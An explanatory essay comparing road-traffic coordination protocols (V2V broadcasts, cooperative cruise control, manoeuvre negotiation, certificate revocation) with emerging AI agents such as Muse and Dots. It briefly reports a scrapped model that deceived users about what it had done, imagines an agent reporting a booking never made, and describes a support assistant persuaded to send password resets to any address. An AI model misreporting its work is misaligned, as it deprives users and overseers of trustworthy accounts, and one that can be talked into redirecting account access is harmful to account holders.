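# Coordination protocols for humans and AI agents of unequal capability: what road traffic shows

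## Why shared protocols are hard when participants differ

A coordination protocol is a shared set of messages and rules that independent participants use to fit their actions together. Road traffic uses several at once. Drivers need only their eyes and hands to use indicators, brake lights and right-of-way rules, but newer protocols require a radio in the car. AI agents are AI systems that act for a person or organisation by using tools and exchanging messages. They have begun to use shared protocols too, such as Agent2Agent, an open protocol for messages between agents from different makers. In both settings, participants differ in equipment, skill, speed or trustworthiness, and a protocol built for the best-equipped must still work when the others are present.

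Four road users arrive at a junction without traffic lights at about the same moment. One car broadcasts its position and speed by vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) radio, which sends messages directly between nearby vehicles. Another car is fifteen years old and has no radio. A third, also without a radio, is on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set gap to the vehicle ahead but does not settle who goes first at a junction. The fourth is a cyclist with one arm out. None of the other three can receive the broadcast, so if the four get across safely, they do it with indicators, eye contact and the cyclist's arm.

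A personal AI agent booking a repair can run into a similar mixture. Suppose a dishwasher stops draining, and its owner asks an agent to find someone who can come this week. The owner is the agent's principal, the person for whom it acts. The manufacturer has its own agent, and the two agents can exchange the model number, the fault and the free slots within seconds. An independent repair firm has only an old web form, whose drop-down list of faults does not include this one. The form is a legacy system, meaning older equipment or software that is still in use but can follow only part of the current protocol, or none of it. A third firm has a clerk who answers the telephone, knows the technicians' routes by heart and may hang up on a synthetic voice.

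Agents that can attempt such a booking reached the public in 2026. Meta's Muse, released in September, can send emails, book appointments and order groceries for its user (ABC News, *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent*, 2026). By late October, more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts (CNA, *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, 2026). OpenAI's Dots went to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. Dots can find that a recently bought television has dropped in price and start a refund request once the user approves (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). Muse can also phone US businesses for subscribers who pay at least $20 a month, and Google's Gemini can already wait on hold and work through phone menus (Keverenge, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, 2026).

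### Four ways participants differ

Participants differ in what they can send and receive. SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025), from the engineering body that writes many vehicle standards, distinguishes sharing state (where a vehicle is, which light is green), sharing intent (a planned path) and seeking agreement on a plan, such as a coordinated merge. Each requires more than the one before. A receiver can use a state message without replying, but an agreement needs messages in both directions. The dishwasher's owner needs an agreement, but the web form can only take a request. Permission matters as much as equipment. Muse is technically able to use a shopping site, but Amazon shut it out, and ABC News described a pop-up telling Muse users that "unauthorized AI" breaks Amazon's conditions of use.

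Participants also differ in how well they decide and act on what they receive. Two drivers can see the same brake lights, and one slows smoothly while the other stamps on the pedal. Among agents the range is wide. A web form stops when a menu option is missing. According to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a Dot helped the journalist Casey Newton with paperwork for an insurance broker. It tracked down the lease, then looked up the other details on city websites and in budget files.

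Participants also differ in how quickly they react. Cars with radios can exchange updates ten times a second, while a clerk may take minutes to come to the phone, and someone who submits a form may get an answer the next day.

The remaining difference is trustworthiness, which covers both whether a sender's messages are true and whether a receiver can keep a confidence. It is rarely all or nothing. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes one roommate's agent asking the other's whether anyone has bought dish soap lately. That seems fine, but the same agent should not be able to ask for the most embarrassing thing the other roommate ever bought. Both answers come from the same list of orders, so a rule that opens or closes the whole list will get one of them wrong.

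These differences don't move together, so participants can't be ranked from the modern and capable down to the old and unreliable. In late September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, the intended successor to the model that runs Dots, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day*. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) called it a delay. An agent built on such a model might deal with the manufacturer's agent, the form and the clerk without error, and then report a booking that nobody had made.

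Muse's telephone calls are the opposite case. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse*, a Reuters report based on internal company posts, described a test in which Meta passed some of the calls to human contractors. A Meta vice president wrote that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests, against a "lower percentage" for the AI. The tests are unpublished, and their results are a poor measure of skill because some of the AI's failures had nothing to do with how well it talked. One employee tried to reach an insurance company through Muse and reported that "they keep hanging up on Muse when they hear it is AI." The humans were slower than the software but better at getting the errand done. But they were not more trustworthy in every respect. Other employees worried that private details would leak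 to call centres, and one found a racist reference by the contractor in a call transcript.

### Cruise control, with and without a radio

Much of the evidence from traffic concerns cars that follow one another. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) automates the following but leaves the steering to the driver. It measures the distance and closing speed to the vehicle ahead, usually by radar, and brakes or accelerates to hold a set gap. Engineers usually give this as a time gap in seconds, which is the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the following car's speed.

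Adaptive cruise control (ACC) has a weakness: each car reacts only to the car directly in front of it. *Using Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control (CACC) to Form High-Performance Vehicle Streams* (Shladover, Nowakowski and Lu, 2014) gives an example in which each car needs 1.5 seconds to sense a change, process it and act. The second car responds 1.5 seconds after the first, the third car can detect only what the second has done, and the fourth car responds 4.5 seconds after the first. Errors grow along with the delay. In tests by California PATH, a research programme at Berkeley, a mild deceleration of 0.1 g by the first car (a tenth of the acceleration of gravity) could easily become 0.3 g by the fourth. Such a line lacks string stability, the property that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car.

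Cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) supplements a car's own sensors with radio messages from the vehicle ahead. When that vehicle's control system issues a command to brake, the follower can receive it within one update interval, 100 milliseconds, and start to slow before the leader's speed has measurably changed. The US Federal Highway Administration built CACC into its research cars by adding a control layer on top of the factory adaptive cruise control and having the cars share speed, heading, location and gap (FHWA, 2015).

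Vehicles that receive information sooner can follow more closely. Shladover and colleagues give an average time gap of about 1.4 seconds for people driving manually and about 0.6 seconds for cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC). At 108 km/h, those gaps are 42 and 18 metres. In simulations, the capacity of a motorway lane rose from the standard 2,000 vehicles an hour to almost 4,000 when every vehicle had CACC. Adaptive cruise control alone had little effect on capacity, however many cars had it.

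### When only some have it

That result depends mostly on the condition "if every vehicle had CACC". A penetration rate is the share of participants that have a given technology. It matters more for cooperative technology than for a seat belt, because a radio link needs equipment at both ends. If equipped cars make up a share *p* of traffic and are scattered at random, the chance that a given car and the one ahead of it both have CACC is *p*². A quarter of pairs can therefore use the link at 50% penetration, but only one in a hundred can at 10%.

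Penetration rates also depend on what one counts. For model year 2023, MITRE's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), which uses data from nine manufacturers, gives rates between 22% and 94% for 14 driver-assistance features. ACC and lane centring were each on more than half of the new vehicles. But the average American passenger vehicle is 12.8 years old, according to the National Safety Council (NSC), which cites an estimate that only 24% of registered vehicles will have ACC with lane centring by 2029. The two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because a car can have one feature without the other, but a feature can clearly reach most new cars long before it reaches most cars on the road. Counts of agent users also depend on the measure. A few weeks after Muse's launch, and some weeks before Meta reached its 10 million accounts, a little over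 3 million people were giving it at least one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*.

One response is to upgrade old equipment instead of waiting for people to replace it. Massow, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperative Adaptive Cruise Control with Constant Distance Gaps for Retrofitted Legacy Vehicles*, fitted production cars with a controller that keeps them less than 3 metres apart as a queue pulls away from a traffic light. They chose retrofitting because traffic flow improves only when a large share of cars have such a controller.

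### When messages fail or mislead

A fallback mode is the behaviour a participant switches to when messages are missing, late or not trusted. Shladover and colleagues describe a cooperative adaptive cruise control (CACC) controller, designed by the Dutch researcher Jeroen Ploeg, with two fallback modes. If the radio link drops, the controller estimates the leader's acceleration from the car's own range measurements, which is slower and noisier than receiving it by radio. If a car without a radio cuts in, the controller can switch to ordinary adaptive cruise control (ACC), which needs a longer gap. In road tests with ordinary drivers, the shortest time-gap setting was 0.6 seconds for CACC and 1.1 seconds for ACC. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that switches between these settings has to open up another 15 metres, and the traffic behind has to make room.

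Meta's human callers were also a fallback mode, and switching to them changed who was listening. Paul reported that a vice president called starting the test without proper disclosures "a miss", and that the company had temporarily withdrawn the feature.

Authentication proves who sent a message, but not that the message is true. A digital signature can show that a radio message came from a car with valid credentials, but that car may still be reporting a hard stop that never happened. A personal agent can also deceive its user, even though the user knows exactly which agent sent the false report.

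Leaving out authentication is worse. Hylak says Meta's AI support assistant would send a password-reset email for any account to any address the requester gave. He guesses that the tool took both the account and the address from the conversation. If the software had determined the account itself, persuading the assistant could not have redirected the email.

### Four questions for each case

The traffic cases and the agent cases use different machinery, and the same four questions make them comparable.

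1. What do the designers assume about those who cannot use the protocol? SAE counts drivers of conventional cars, pedestrians and cyclists as possible participants in cooperative driving, but the pedestrians and cyclists only if they carry a compatible device. It also notes that automated driving need not depend on cooperation to be safe, which leaves room for the cyclist who has only an arm.

2. What happens when a message is missing? Silence on the radio can mean an empty road, a car without a radio or a lost message. Silence after a web form can mean that the firm is fully booked or that nobody has read the request. A participant that treats all of these alike will sometimes be badly wrong.

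3. How does a receiver check a claim? Besides authentication there is the plausibility check, a test of whether a message fits physics, earlier messages or the receiver's own observations. Its reach is limited. A car's sensors can directly measure only its immediate neighbours, as Shladover and colleagues point out, while its radio picks up claims from vehicles well beyond them.

4. Who gains, and who pays? The first buyer of a car radio pays for it and finds almost nobody to talk to. Truck operators interviewed for CHAUFFEUR, a European project of the 1990s on coupling trucks electronically, said they would not change their routes just to couple with another company's trucks. With telephone agents the bill may fall on people who never signed up for one. Loosemore (2026), in *AI Agents Hit The Phones*, expects such agents could vastly increase the number of calls that organisations receive.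 The subscriber pays Meta, and the firm being called pays the clerk.

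## Vehicle-to-vehicle messages among cars with and without radios

A car with a V2V radio broadcasts a short report about itself several times a second and receives the same kind of report from every equipped car within range. North America uses the Basic Safety Message (BSM) for this, and Europe uses the similar Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM). Neither message has an addressee or requires a reply, so a car can start broadcasting without first identifying the cars nearby, but it gets no confirmation of which cars received the message.

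### What a car broadcasts

SAE J2735, the standard behind the BSM, is a dictionary of road-traffic messages. Every BSM carries the same core fields.

| Field | Content | Use to the receiver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message count | A number that rises by one with each message | Shows that a message went missing |
| Temporary ID | Four random bytes, replaced every few minutes | Links messages into one track without identifying the car |
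| Time mark | Milliseconds within the current minute | Corrects for the age of the message |
| Position | Latitude, longitude, elevation and estimated accuracy | Places the sender on the road and, if the fix is good enough, in a lane |
| Motion | Speed, heading, gear and steering-wheel angle | Projects the sender's path forward |
| Acceleration | Forward, sideways and vertical acceleration, and rate of turn | Reveals braking or swerving |
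| Brakes | Wheel brakes, anti-lock system, traction and stability control | Shows braking before the speed has changed much |
| Size | Length and width | Gives the position of the bumpers |

The time mark lets a receiver correct for delay. At 100 km/h a car covers almost 3 metres in 100 milliseconds, so a receiver that ignored that delay would place the sender more than half a car's length behind its true position. A second, optional part of the message can add the path just driven, a predicted path and flags for events such as hard braking. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, argued in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2017) that radio can supply predicted paths and driver actions, while another car's sensors cannot.

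The CAM carries much the same information on a different schedule. A car normally sends a BSM ten times a second, or less often when the radio channel is crowded. A car that sends CAMs checks at least ten times a second whether its position has changed by more than 4 metres, its speed by more than 0.5 metres per second or its heading by more than 4 degrees since its last CAM. If any of these has, it sends a new one. Otherwise it sends one a second. A car on a motorway at 30 metres per second therefore sends at least five a second, while a car waiting at a red light sends one.

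NHTSA put the range of vehicle-to-vehicle radio at 300 metres or more, nearly double that of some sensors of the time. The signal also gets around corners and past other vehicles, which block a camera's view.

### From message to warning

The message describes only the sender, so the receiving car has to work out whether there is danger. *Vehicle Basic Safety Communication Functional Area*, a list of requirements from the planning agency COMPASS Idaho, includes the central step of calculating vehicle paths to determine whether a collision is impending. After checking the sender's digital signature, the software converts the sender's position into one relative to its own car. It then classifies the sender as ahead in the same lane, in a neighbouring lane, oncoming or crossing, projects both cars' paths, and compares when each car would reach the point where the paths meet.

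Suppose two cars approach a blind crossing at right angles, each travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and 60 metres from the crossing. They are about 85 metres apart, and both will reach the crossing in four seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs 41 metres to stop. If a hedge hides the cars from each other until both are 30 metres from the crossing, a driver or camera will see the other car too late to stop in time. A radio warning sent at 60 metres would leave enough room, but neither driver gets one unless both cars have radios.

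Iteris' *VS02*, part of a reference design for connected vehicles, lists six situations for such warnings: crossing traffic, emergency braking ahead, an imminent rear-end crash, a car in the blind spot, an oncoming car during a left turn and a sending vehicle that has lost control. The emergency-braking warning works even when a van without a radio is driving between two equipped cars. If the front car brakes hard, the rear car gets the message before the van's brake lights come on.

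These warnings advise a human driver, who can drive as usual without them. The risk is that drivers learn to assume there is no danger when they get no warning. SANDAG's *Vehicle Basic Safety Communication Functional Area*, a similar list from San Diego's regional planners, requires the car to notify its driver when safety applications are offline. This notice can alert drivers to a fault in their own radio, but it can't tell them that another car has no radio.

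### The arithmetic of adoption

The *p*² rule for cooperative cruise control holds for any two cars that meet, as long as equipped cars mix at random with the rest.

| Share of cars with a radio | Pairs in which both have one | Pairs in which at least one has one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1% | 19% |
| 30% | 9% | 51% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 70% | 49% | 91% |

Coverage grows slowly at first. Raising the share of cars with radios from 10% to 20% adds 3 percentage points to the share of encounters in which both cars have one, while going from 60% to 70% adds 13. Slow fleet turnover prolongs this early stage. If new cars replaced 6% of the fleet each year and every one of them had a radio, the share of cars with radios would reach 30% after five years, enough to cover about one encounter in eleven, and 70% after nearly twelve.

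The same arithmetic explains why buyers hold back. Someone who buys a radio when a share *p* of cars have one can use it in a share *p* of encounters. The other driver in each of those encounters also benefits, at no extra cost. If a warning is worth the same to both drivers, the buyer pays the full price of the radio for half of its benefit. NHTSA called this a network externality and based much of its case for requiring radios on it.

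Random mixing is a simplification, and vehicles with radios can meet more often than it predicts. If a delivery company equips every van at one depot, those vans can warn each other all day even while the national share of equipped vehicles is close to zero. A carmaker that equips one popular model doesn't get this advantage, because its cars are spread out.

### Reporting road users that have no radio

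The last column of the adoption table is much more encouraging than the middle one. It gives the share of encounters in which somebody could receive a warning if somebody else could send it. Collective perception provides a sender, because an equipped car broadcasts its own position and a list of the objects its cameras and radars have detected, such as an old car, a pedestrian or a cyclist. The receiver treats a listed object much as it treats a car that reported itself. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS)* (2024), a study by the European telecommunications standards body, describes these reports as the way to share the status of unconnected objects.

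Sharing sensor detections helps more when more cars can see the object. If *k* cars can see a cyclist and each has a radio and suitable sensors with probability *p*, the chance that at least one reports the cyclist is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 10% adoption, that chance is 41% with five cars in view, 19% with two, and zero with none. An ordinary V2V broadcast would never report the cyclist, whatever the adoption rate.

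Those figures are upper limits. The formula assumes that each car's view is independent, but a parked lorry that hides the cyclist from one driver also hides the cyclist from the drivers queuing behind. One oncoming car is therefore much more useful than three cars in the same lane. The reporting car also adds its own position error to any error in its estimate of where the cyclist is. When many cars have radios, a dozen may report the same cyclist and crowd the channel with duplicate messages. Even so, these reports do more than any other part of V2V for people who haven't bought a radio.

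### Four classes of cooperation

BSMs, CAMs and collective perception messages all share status, the least demanding class in J3216, SAE's taxonomy of cooperative driving. An indicator light shares intent crudely, while a broadcast trajectory shares it more precisely by giving the planned path with times. A car that seeks agreement asks others to change their plans, and they may decline.

Prescriptive messages, which tell a car what to do, go further than any other class. ETSI describes a police motorcyclist who instructs one car to follow, a second to slow down and open a gap, and a third to stay in its lane. The motorcycle needs special permission from an authority to send these messages. The receiving car still checks the message before acting, and it must give a reason if it refuses, such as having detected misbehaviour by the sender. A red traffic light is an older prescriptive message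 that works on everyone who can see it, but the radio version works only on cars with the right equipment. ETSI warns that an unconnected car may take a gap opened for another vehicle.

The more demanding classes require more than a radio. ETSI separates "release 1" vehicles, which can send status messages, from "release 2" vehicles, which can also negotiate. A release 1 car provides useful information but is a legacy system when cars need to negotiate, so for agreements the *p* in the adoption formula includes only release 2 cars.

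### One lane-change request

In this example, a blue car on a three-lane motorway is behind a line of slower vehicles in the right-hand lane. It needs a gap in the middle lane, where a white car with priority is coming up from behind. Under the protocol that ETSI outlines, the exchange runs as follows.

1. Both cars regularly broadcast a reference trajectory, the path each currently plans to drive. It has to be free of conflicts, so the blue car's reference trajectory keeps it in the right-hand lane, slowing down behind the line.
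2. The blue car adds a requested trajectory, which leads into the middle lane in front of the white car.
3. The white car's software checks whether the request collides with its own plan. If so, it looks for a way to make room and calculates the cost.
4. If the cost is low enough, the white car broadcasts a slower reference trajectory, together with an acceptance. It could also move to the third lane, but then it would have to start a negotiation of its own with any car there.
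5. The blue car's own sensors confirm that the gap exists. Only then does it move.

If the white car refuses, it keeps its trajectory and can send a refusal that identifies the requested trajectory. The blue car stays where it is and may try a different request or ask another car.

Silence leads to the same result, which is the design's best feature. ETSI's basic version has no explicit replies, and a car shows consent only by changing its trajectory. If the white car does not change its trajectory, it may have declined, the request may have been lost, or the car may be too old to process it. The blue car cannot tell which of these happened and does not need to, because it was already following a safe plan when it sent the request and loses only some time by continuing with it.

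A car without a radio can't receive requests from other cars, so a car with a radio needs sensors to detect it. An unconnected car can also disrupt an agreement between two others by driving into the gap. In that case, ETSI says the ordinary traffic rules apply. If two equipped cars keep broadcasting conflicting plans, perhaps because one accepts a half-second safety margin and the other requires more than a second, both must switch to a fallback, typically slowing down, even if one has priority.

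The scoring of trajectories is less convincing. Each car rates trajectories from −1, the most desirable, to +1, the least desirable it would accept to help another car. Manufacturers use their own formulas, so the same trajectory gets different scores in different cars. In ETSI's example of a lane closed by an accident, a car that must merge or stop gets the gap ahead of one changing lanes by choice, because the gap would lower its score by much more. Software that exaggerated a car's need could get the gap in the same way, and the exaggeration would be hard to prove without a common formula.

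Privacy causes a smaller problem. Cars change their temporary IDs so that nobody can track them, but if a car did this halfway through a lane change, it would seem to disappear to the car it was coordinating with. ETSI suggests letting cars keep the same ID for a limited time during a manoeuvre.

A second draft, SAE J3186, published as SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), covers the same kind of request between vehicles. It lets a car describe the piece of road it wants as a box at a given position, a box next to one or two named vehicles, or a trajectory. ETSI's study uses only trajectories. The two organisations intend to harmonise their work, and they have good reason to do so before carmakers ship anything, because software written to read trajectories can't interpret a request in box form.

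### What a request adds

A car with better information may still have to wait. In *Negotiation in Cooperative Maneuvering using Conflict Analysis*, Wang, Avedisov and colleagues (2024) examined a car waiting to turn right onto a main road while another car approaches. Both cars broadcast their speed and acceleration limits, which the waiting car uses to calculate two time ranges.

Suppose the approaching car will enter the junction between 5 and 9 seconds from now, and the turning car can be clear of it after 7 seconds at the earliest and 11 at the latest. If the turning car could be clear within 5 seconds, it could go without negotiating. If it needed at least 10, it would have to wait. At 7 seconds, the outcome depends on what the approaching driver does, so without negotiation the turning car waits to be safe, often unnecessarily. If it sends a request instead, the approaching car can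 accept on condition that the turning car is clear within 9 seconds. One round of messages is enough because both cars have already declared limits that allow this.

Wang and colleagues tried this on the University of Michigan's test track with two real cars, driven by people and fitted with commercially available radios that sent messages of about 100 bytes. Negotiation saved time compared with sharing only status and intent, but it saved less as the communication delay grew. The experiment is good evidence that cars can benefit from making requests as well as broadcasting. It is weaker evidence about traffic, because both cars had radios and no third car without one interfered. The method also treats a car's declared limits as non-negotiable, which rewards cars for declaring narrow limits.

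### How a new radio became a legacy system

All of this depends on cars with radios being able to receive each other's messages, which is no longer a safe assumption in the United States. In 1999 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, reserved 75 megahertz of spectrum near 5.9 gigahertz for intelligent transport. The technology was dedicated short-range communications (DSRC), a relative of Wi-Fi. Cadillac fitted it to the CTS saloon in 2017, but few other carmakers adopted it.

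In January 2017 NHTSA proposed to require V2V radios in all new light vehicles. It believed that without a mandate a critical mass of equipped cars would take "many years to develop, if ever". It estimated that two of the possible warning applications would prevent hundreds of thousands of crashes and more than a thousand deaths a year. The requirement would cost roughly $135 to $300 per new vehicle, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *DOT Releases Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Vehicle to Vehicle Communications*. The proposal specified the message and the radio, DSRC, but left the warnings to the manufacturers. A carmaker could use another radio only if it could exchange messages with DSRC radios.

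That last condition soon became awkward because a competitor to DSRC had appeared. Cellular vehicle-to-everything (C-V2X) derives from mobile-phone technology, although cars using it can send messages directly to each other without a phone mast. DSRC and C-V2X radios cannot decode each other's signals, so cars using different systems cannot receive each other's BSMs, even when the messages have the same format. SAE International's *V2X Communications Message Set Dictionary* (2020) defines that format and is meant to be independent of the radio used.

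A split like this reduces the proportion of pairs of cars that can communicate from *p*² to *p*² × (*q*² + (1 − *q*)²), where *p* is the share of cars equipped with a radio and *q* is the share of those cars that have one type rather than the other. With 30% of cars equipped and an even split, the proportion drops from 9% to 4.5%. A car with both radios avoids the loss, and so does a roadside station that repeats messages from one system on the other, but someone has to pay for the duplicate equipment.

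The FCC settled the American contest in November 2020 by giving the lower 45 megahertz of the band to Wi-Fi and other unlicensed uses, keeping 30 for transport and ordering the transport users to move to C-V2X. FCC's *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024) restates the reasons: the services planned for DSRC had not materialised in 20 years, other technology could provide the safety features or already did, and Wi-Fi would make good use of the spectrum. Transport groups challenged the decision and lost in a federal appeals court in 2022.

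NHTSA withdrew its proposal on 20 November 2023, citing the new radio technology and the changed spectrum rules (Federal Register, 2023). The proposal had drawn 492 comments. More than 100 came from organisations, most of which supported a mandate, while most individuals were worried about hacking, privacy or sensitivity to radio waves.

This history is somewhat circular. NHTSA expected few cars to have radios without a mandate, and it never issued one. The FCC then treated the shortage of radios as a reason to take away spectrum, and NHTSA cited that decision when it gave up on the mandate. The FCC did have a point about alternatives. Adaptive cruise control spread to more than half of new cars without a mandate because it works for a buyer even when no other car has it. But NHTSA had argued in 2017 that sensors and radios complement each other, and even a better radar cannot detect a car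 behind a building.

### Where deployment stands in late 2026

The FCC's *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025) sets 14 December 2026 as the end of DSRC in the United States. After that date, a car whose only radio is DSRC will be unable to exchange V2V messages. Operators could not register new DSRC roadside units after 11 February 2025, but they could run DSRC and C-V2X side by side until the deadline, which is a sensible way to retire a protocol. The FCC described two decades of DSRC deployment as "extremely sparse" and counted 124 active licensees, many of which probably had no roadside units in the part of the band they had to leave. Twenty-eight of the licensees had received early permission to use C-V2X.

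Europe kept a DSRC-type radio, ITS-G5. Volkswagen made it standard on the eighth-generation Golf, a family car launched in late 2019, though no law required it. The European Commission tried to build EU-wide rules around ITS-G5 the same year, but member states blocked them, partly because some wanted room for C-V2X. European spectrum rules permit both, and ETSI designed manoeuvre coordination to run over either. Europe therefore still has the compatibility problem that the FCC removed by regulation, but it also has more DSRC-type cars to protect than the United States did.

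China chose C-V2X early and reserved 20 megahertz for it in 2018. The standard from China's society of automotive engineers (CSAE, 2017) also has a Basic Safety Message, with warnings for emergency braking, blind spots and loss of control. The newer, 5G-based version of C-V2X cannot decode signals from the older LTE version, so even a country that avoided the contest with DSRC can end up with two generations on the road.

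Chinese policy puts more emphasis on roadside equipment. In 2024 the government selected 20 pilot cities and groups of cities for projects that connect vehicles to this equipment and to shared computing. A roadside station with cameras can detect both cars at a junction, so it can warn a driver even if only one of the cars has a radio. With 10% of cars equipped, such a station could warn at least one driver in 19% of encounters at its junction, compared with 1% when cars rely on each other's broadcasts.

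## Detecting false messages from authenticated vehicles

A radio warning is most useful when the receiver cannot see the car that sent it, but that is also when the receiver is least able to check the warning. A digital signature rules out forgery and tampering, but the car that signed the message may still have sent a false report.

### Signatures and short-lived certificates

Each car holds a private key (a secret number) and a certificate containing the matching public key. The car's radio calculates a signature from the private key and each message it sends. A receiver uses the public key to check that the signature fits the message, then checks that an authority it trusts has signed the certificate.

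One permanent certificate per car would be enough for this, but it would work like a number plate that anyone with a radio could read from hundreds of metres away. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes the leading American design for avoiding this problem. The Security Credential Management System (SCMS) gives a car at least 20 certificates for each week, and the car switches between them, for example every five minutes. An earlier trial gave every certificate its own five-minute slot. Each car needed 105,120 certificates a year, and more than 95% of them would have expired unused because most cars spend most of the day parked. At twenty a week, each car needs 1,040 a year, but 300 million vehicles would still need about 300 billion.

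Changing certificates protects drivers from eavesdroppers, but the issuer could still track drivers. The SCMS therefore requires separate organisations to divide the work of issuing certificates.

| Body | What it does | What it cannot find out alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registration authority | Checks a car's request, splits it into requests for single certificates and shuffles them with other cars' requests | What the certificates contain |
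| Pseudonym certificate authority | Issues the short-lived certificates | Which car receives them |
| Two linkage authorities | Supply hidden values that tie one car's certificates together | Which certificates belong together, since each authority has only half of the value |
| Misbehaviour authority | Collects complaints and decides which cars to revoke | Which car a certificate belongs to |

Revoking a car means telling all the others to reject its certificates, but listing thousands of them for every bad radio would take too much space. Instead, each of the two linkage authorities keeps a secret seed for the car and calculates a new one every week: *s*(*i*) = *H*(*s*(*i* − 1)). *H* is a hash, a function that is easy to calculate and practically impossible to reverse. Every certificate carries a value that combines numbers derived from both authorities' seeds for that week. To revoke the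 car, the misbehaviour authority publishes the two current seeds. Other cars can then work out the values for this and every later week, but nobody can work backwards to find where the car had been. One entry of about 40 bytes can cancel a three-year supply of 3,120 certificates.

### What happens when cars believe a false message

Brecht and colleagues give the example of a car with valid certificates that reports its position 3 metres too far to the left. Where people drive on the right, the reported position is in the path of oncoming traffic and sets off warnings in the cars coming towards it. Their drivers get the same warning whether the car's owner tampered with the radio or a garage fitted the antenna badly.

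Gaber, Wahid and colleagues (2026), in *Attack Injection to Vehicle Reactions*, simulated what happens when cars act on false messages. A fifth of their 1,870 vehicles sent false data, and software adjusted the speed of 150 others according to the messages they received. In one encounter, a stationary car reported a speed of 46 metres per second (166 km/h). The car behind it, which was almost at rest, accelerated towards a target speed of 18 metres per second and hit the stationary car two seconds later.

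Collisions rose from 66 without attacks to 105 when attackers falsified speeds. In each of the other eight groups of attacks, the total stayed within ten of 66, sometimes below it. The researchers ran each condition once, in a single traffic scenario, so only the effect of false speeds stands out. They also disabled the simulator's safe-speed check whenever a car was following a message-based command. The experiment therefore shows the danger of letting messages override a car's own sensors, but provides little evidence about cars that use both.

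### Checking a claim of hard braking

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) when it receives a signed message from a vehicle 30 metres ahead in the same lane. The vehicle had been driving at the same speed and now reports braking at 8 metres per second squared, which is close to the limit for tyres on a dry road. If the figure had been 15, the car's software could have rejected the message immediately.

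Radar is the best test if it has a clear view. After half a second of such braking, the sender's speed would have fallen to 16 metres per second and the gap would have shrunk from 30 metres to 29. The change in distance is weak evidence because the reported positions contain errors. *Beyond Line of Sight* (Antonopoulos, Bolovinou and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard deviation of ordinary satellite positioning at about 0.30 metres, which is optimistic for a street lined with tall buildings. For the gap between two cars, the errors combine to about 0.42 metres, so a difference of one metre is only just distinguishable from error. Closing speed is much clearer evidence, because the radar should measure 4 metres per second if the claim is true and zero if the sender is not braking.

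If a van is between the two cars, 12 metres ahead of the receiver, the radar detects the van driving at a steady speed, which neither confirms nor refutes the claim.

The receiver can still compare the message with the sender's earlier ones. At 20 metres per second, positions reported a tenth of a second apart should differ by 2 metres, and once braking starts, the reported speed should fall by 0.8 metres per second with each message. A track that jumps fails this test. A sender that appears 30 metres ahead without any history is also suspicious, although an honest car that has just changed its temporary ID looks the same. The test misses a sender whose positions are all wrong by the same amount, because the false track moves as the real car does.

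Reports from nearby cars can expose that error. A car in the next lane may be able to see past the van and list what it detects in a collective perception message. Antonopoulos and colleagues propose checking that a car claiming to be within another car's view appears in that car's list, and that two cars' lists agree wherever their views overlap. A sender is more suspect if several others contradict it than if only one does.

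Bayes' rule shows how much weight such reports deserve. Suppose that 90% of claims that reach this stage are true, and that a neighbour's sensors miss 10% of the cars in view and wrongly report a car in 5% of empty places. If one neighbour reports no car at the claimed position, the odds that the claim is true fall from 9 to 1 to about 0.95 to 1 (9 × 0.10 / 0.95), a probability of 49%. A second neighbour's matching report lowers the probability to 9% if the two neighbours' errors are independent. If the same van blocks both views and their software mistakes a blocked view for an empty road, the second report adds no information.

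### From suspicion to revocation

Local checks protect only the car that makes them. In the SCMS design, getting a bad sender off the air takes several more steps.

1. The receiving car runs its local checks. ETSI divides these into detecting false information in routine broadcasts, detecting false warnings and evaluating trust in the sender.
2. If a message looks wrong, the car stores it with the sender's certificate, adds its own signature and encrypts the report for the misbehaviour authority. A proxy hides the car's network address, and the registration authority shuffles reports from many cars so that nobody can reconstruct the reporter's route.
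3. The misbehaviour authority looks for patterns across the reports. To learn whether two certificates belong to the same car, it has to get encrypted values from the pseudonym certificate authority and ask a linkage authority, which can answer with just yes or no.
4. If the authority decides against the car, it publishes the car's seeds on a revocation list, and the registration authority refuses to supply new certificates.

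Brecht and colleagues left the detection algorithms for steps 1 and 3 to other research, so the design specifies in detail how to punish a bad sender but not how to recognise one.

Revocation is also slow and has limited capacity. The design assumes that every car can store at least 10,000 list entries, about 400 kilobytes, which is enough to revoke one car in 30,000 in a fleet of 300 million. If one radio in a thousand were faulty, the list would need 300,000 entries, and a car with the minimum storage could keep only a thirtieth of them. Cars can pass the list to each other, and Brecht and colleagues cite a simulation in which a single roadside station supplied the Zurich area within a few hours. But *Towards a Zero Trust Decentralized Identity Management System for Secure Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes timely distribution as difficult in dense traffic. Even a list that arrived within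 minutes would be too late to help the driver behind the van.

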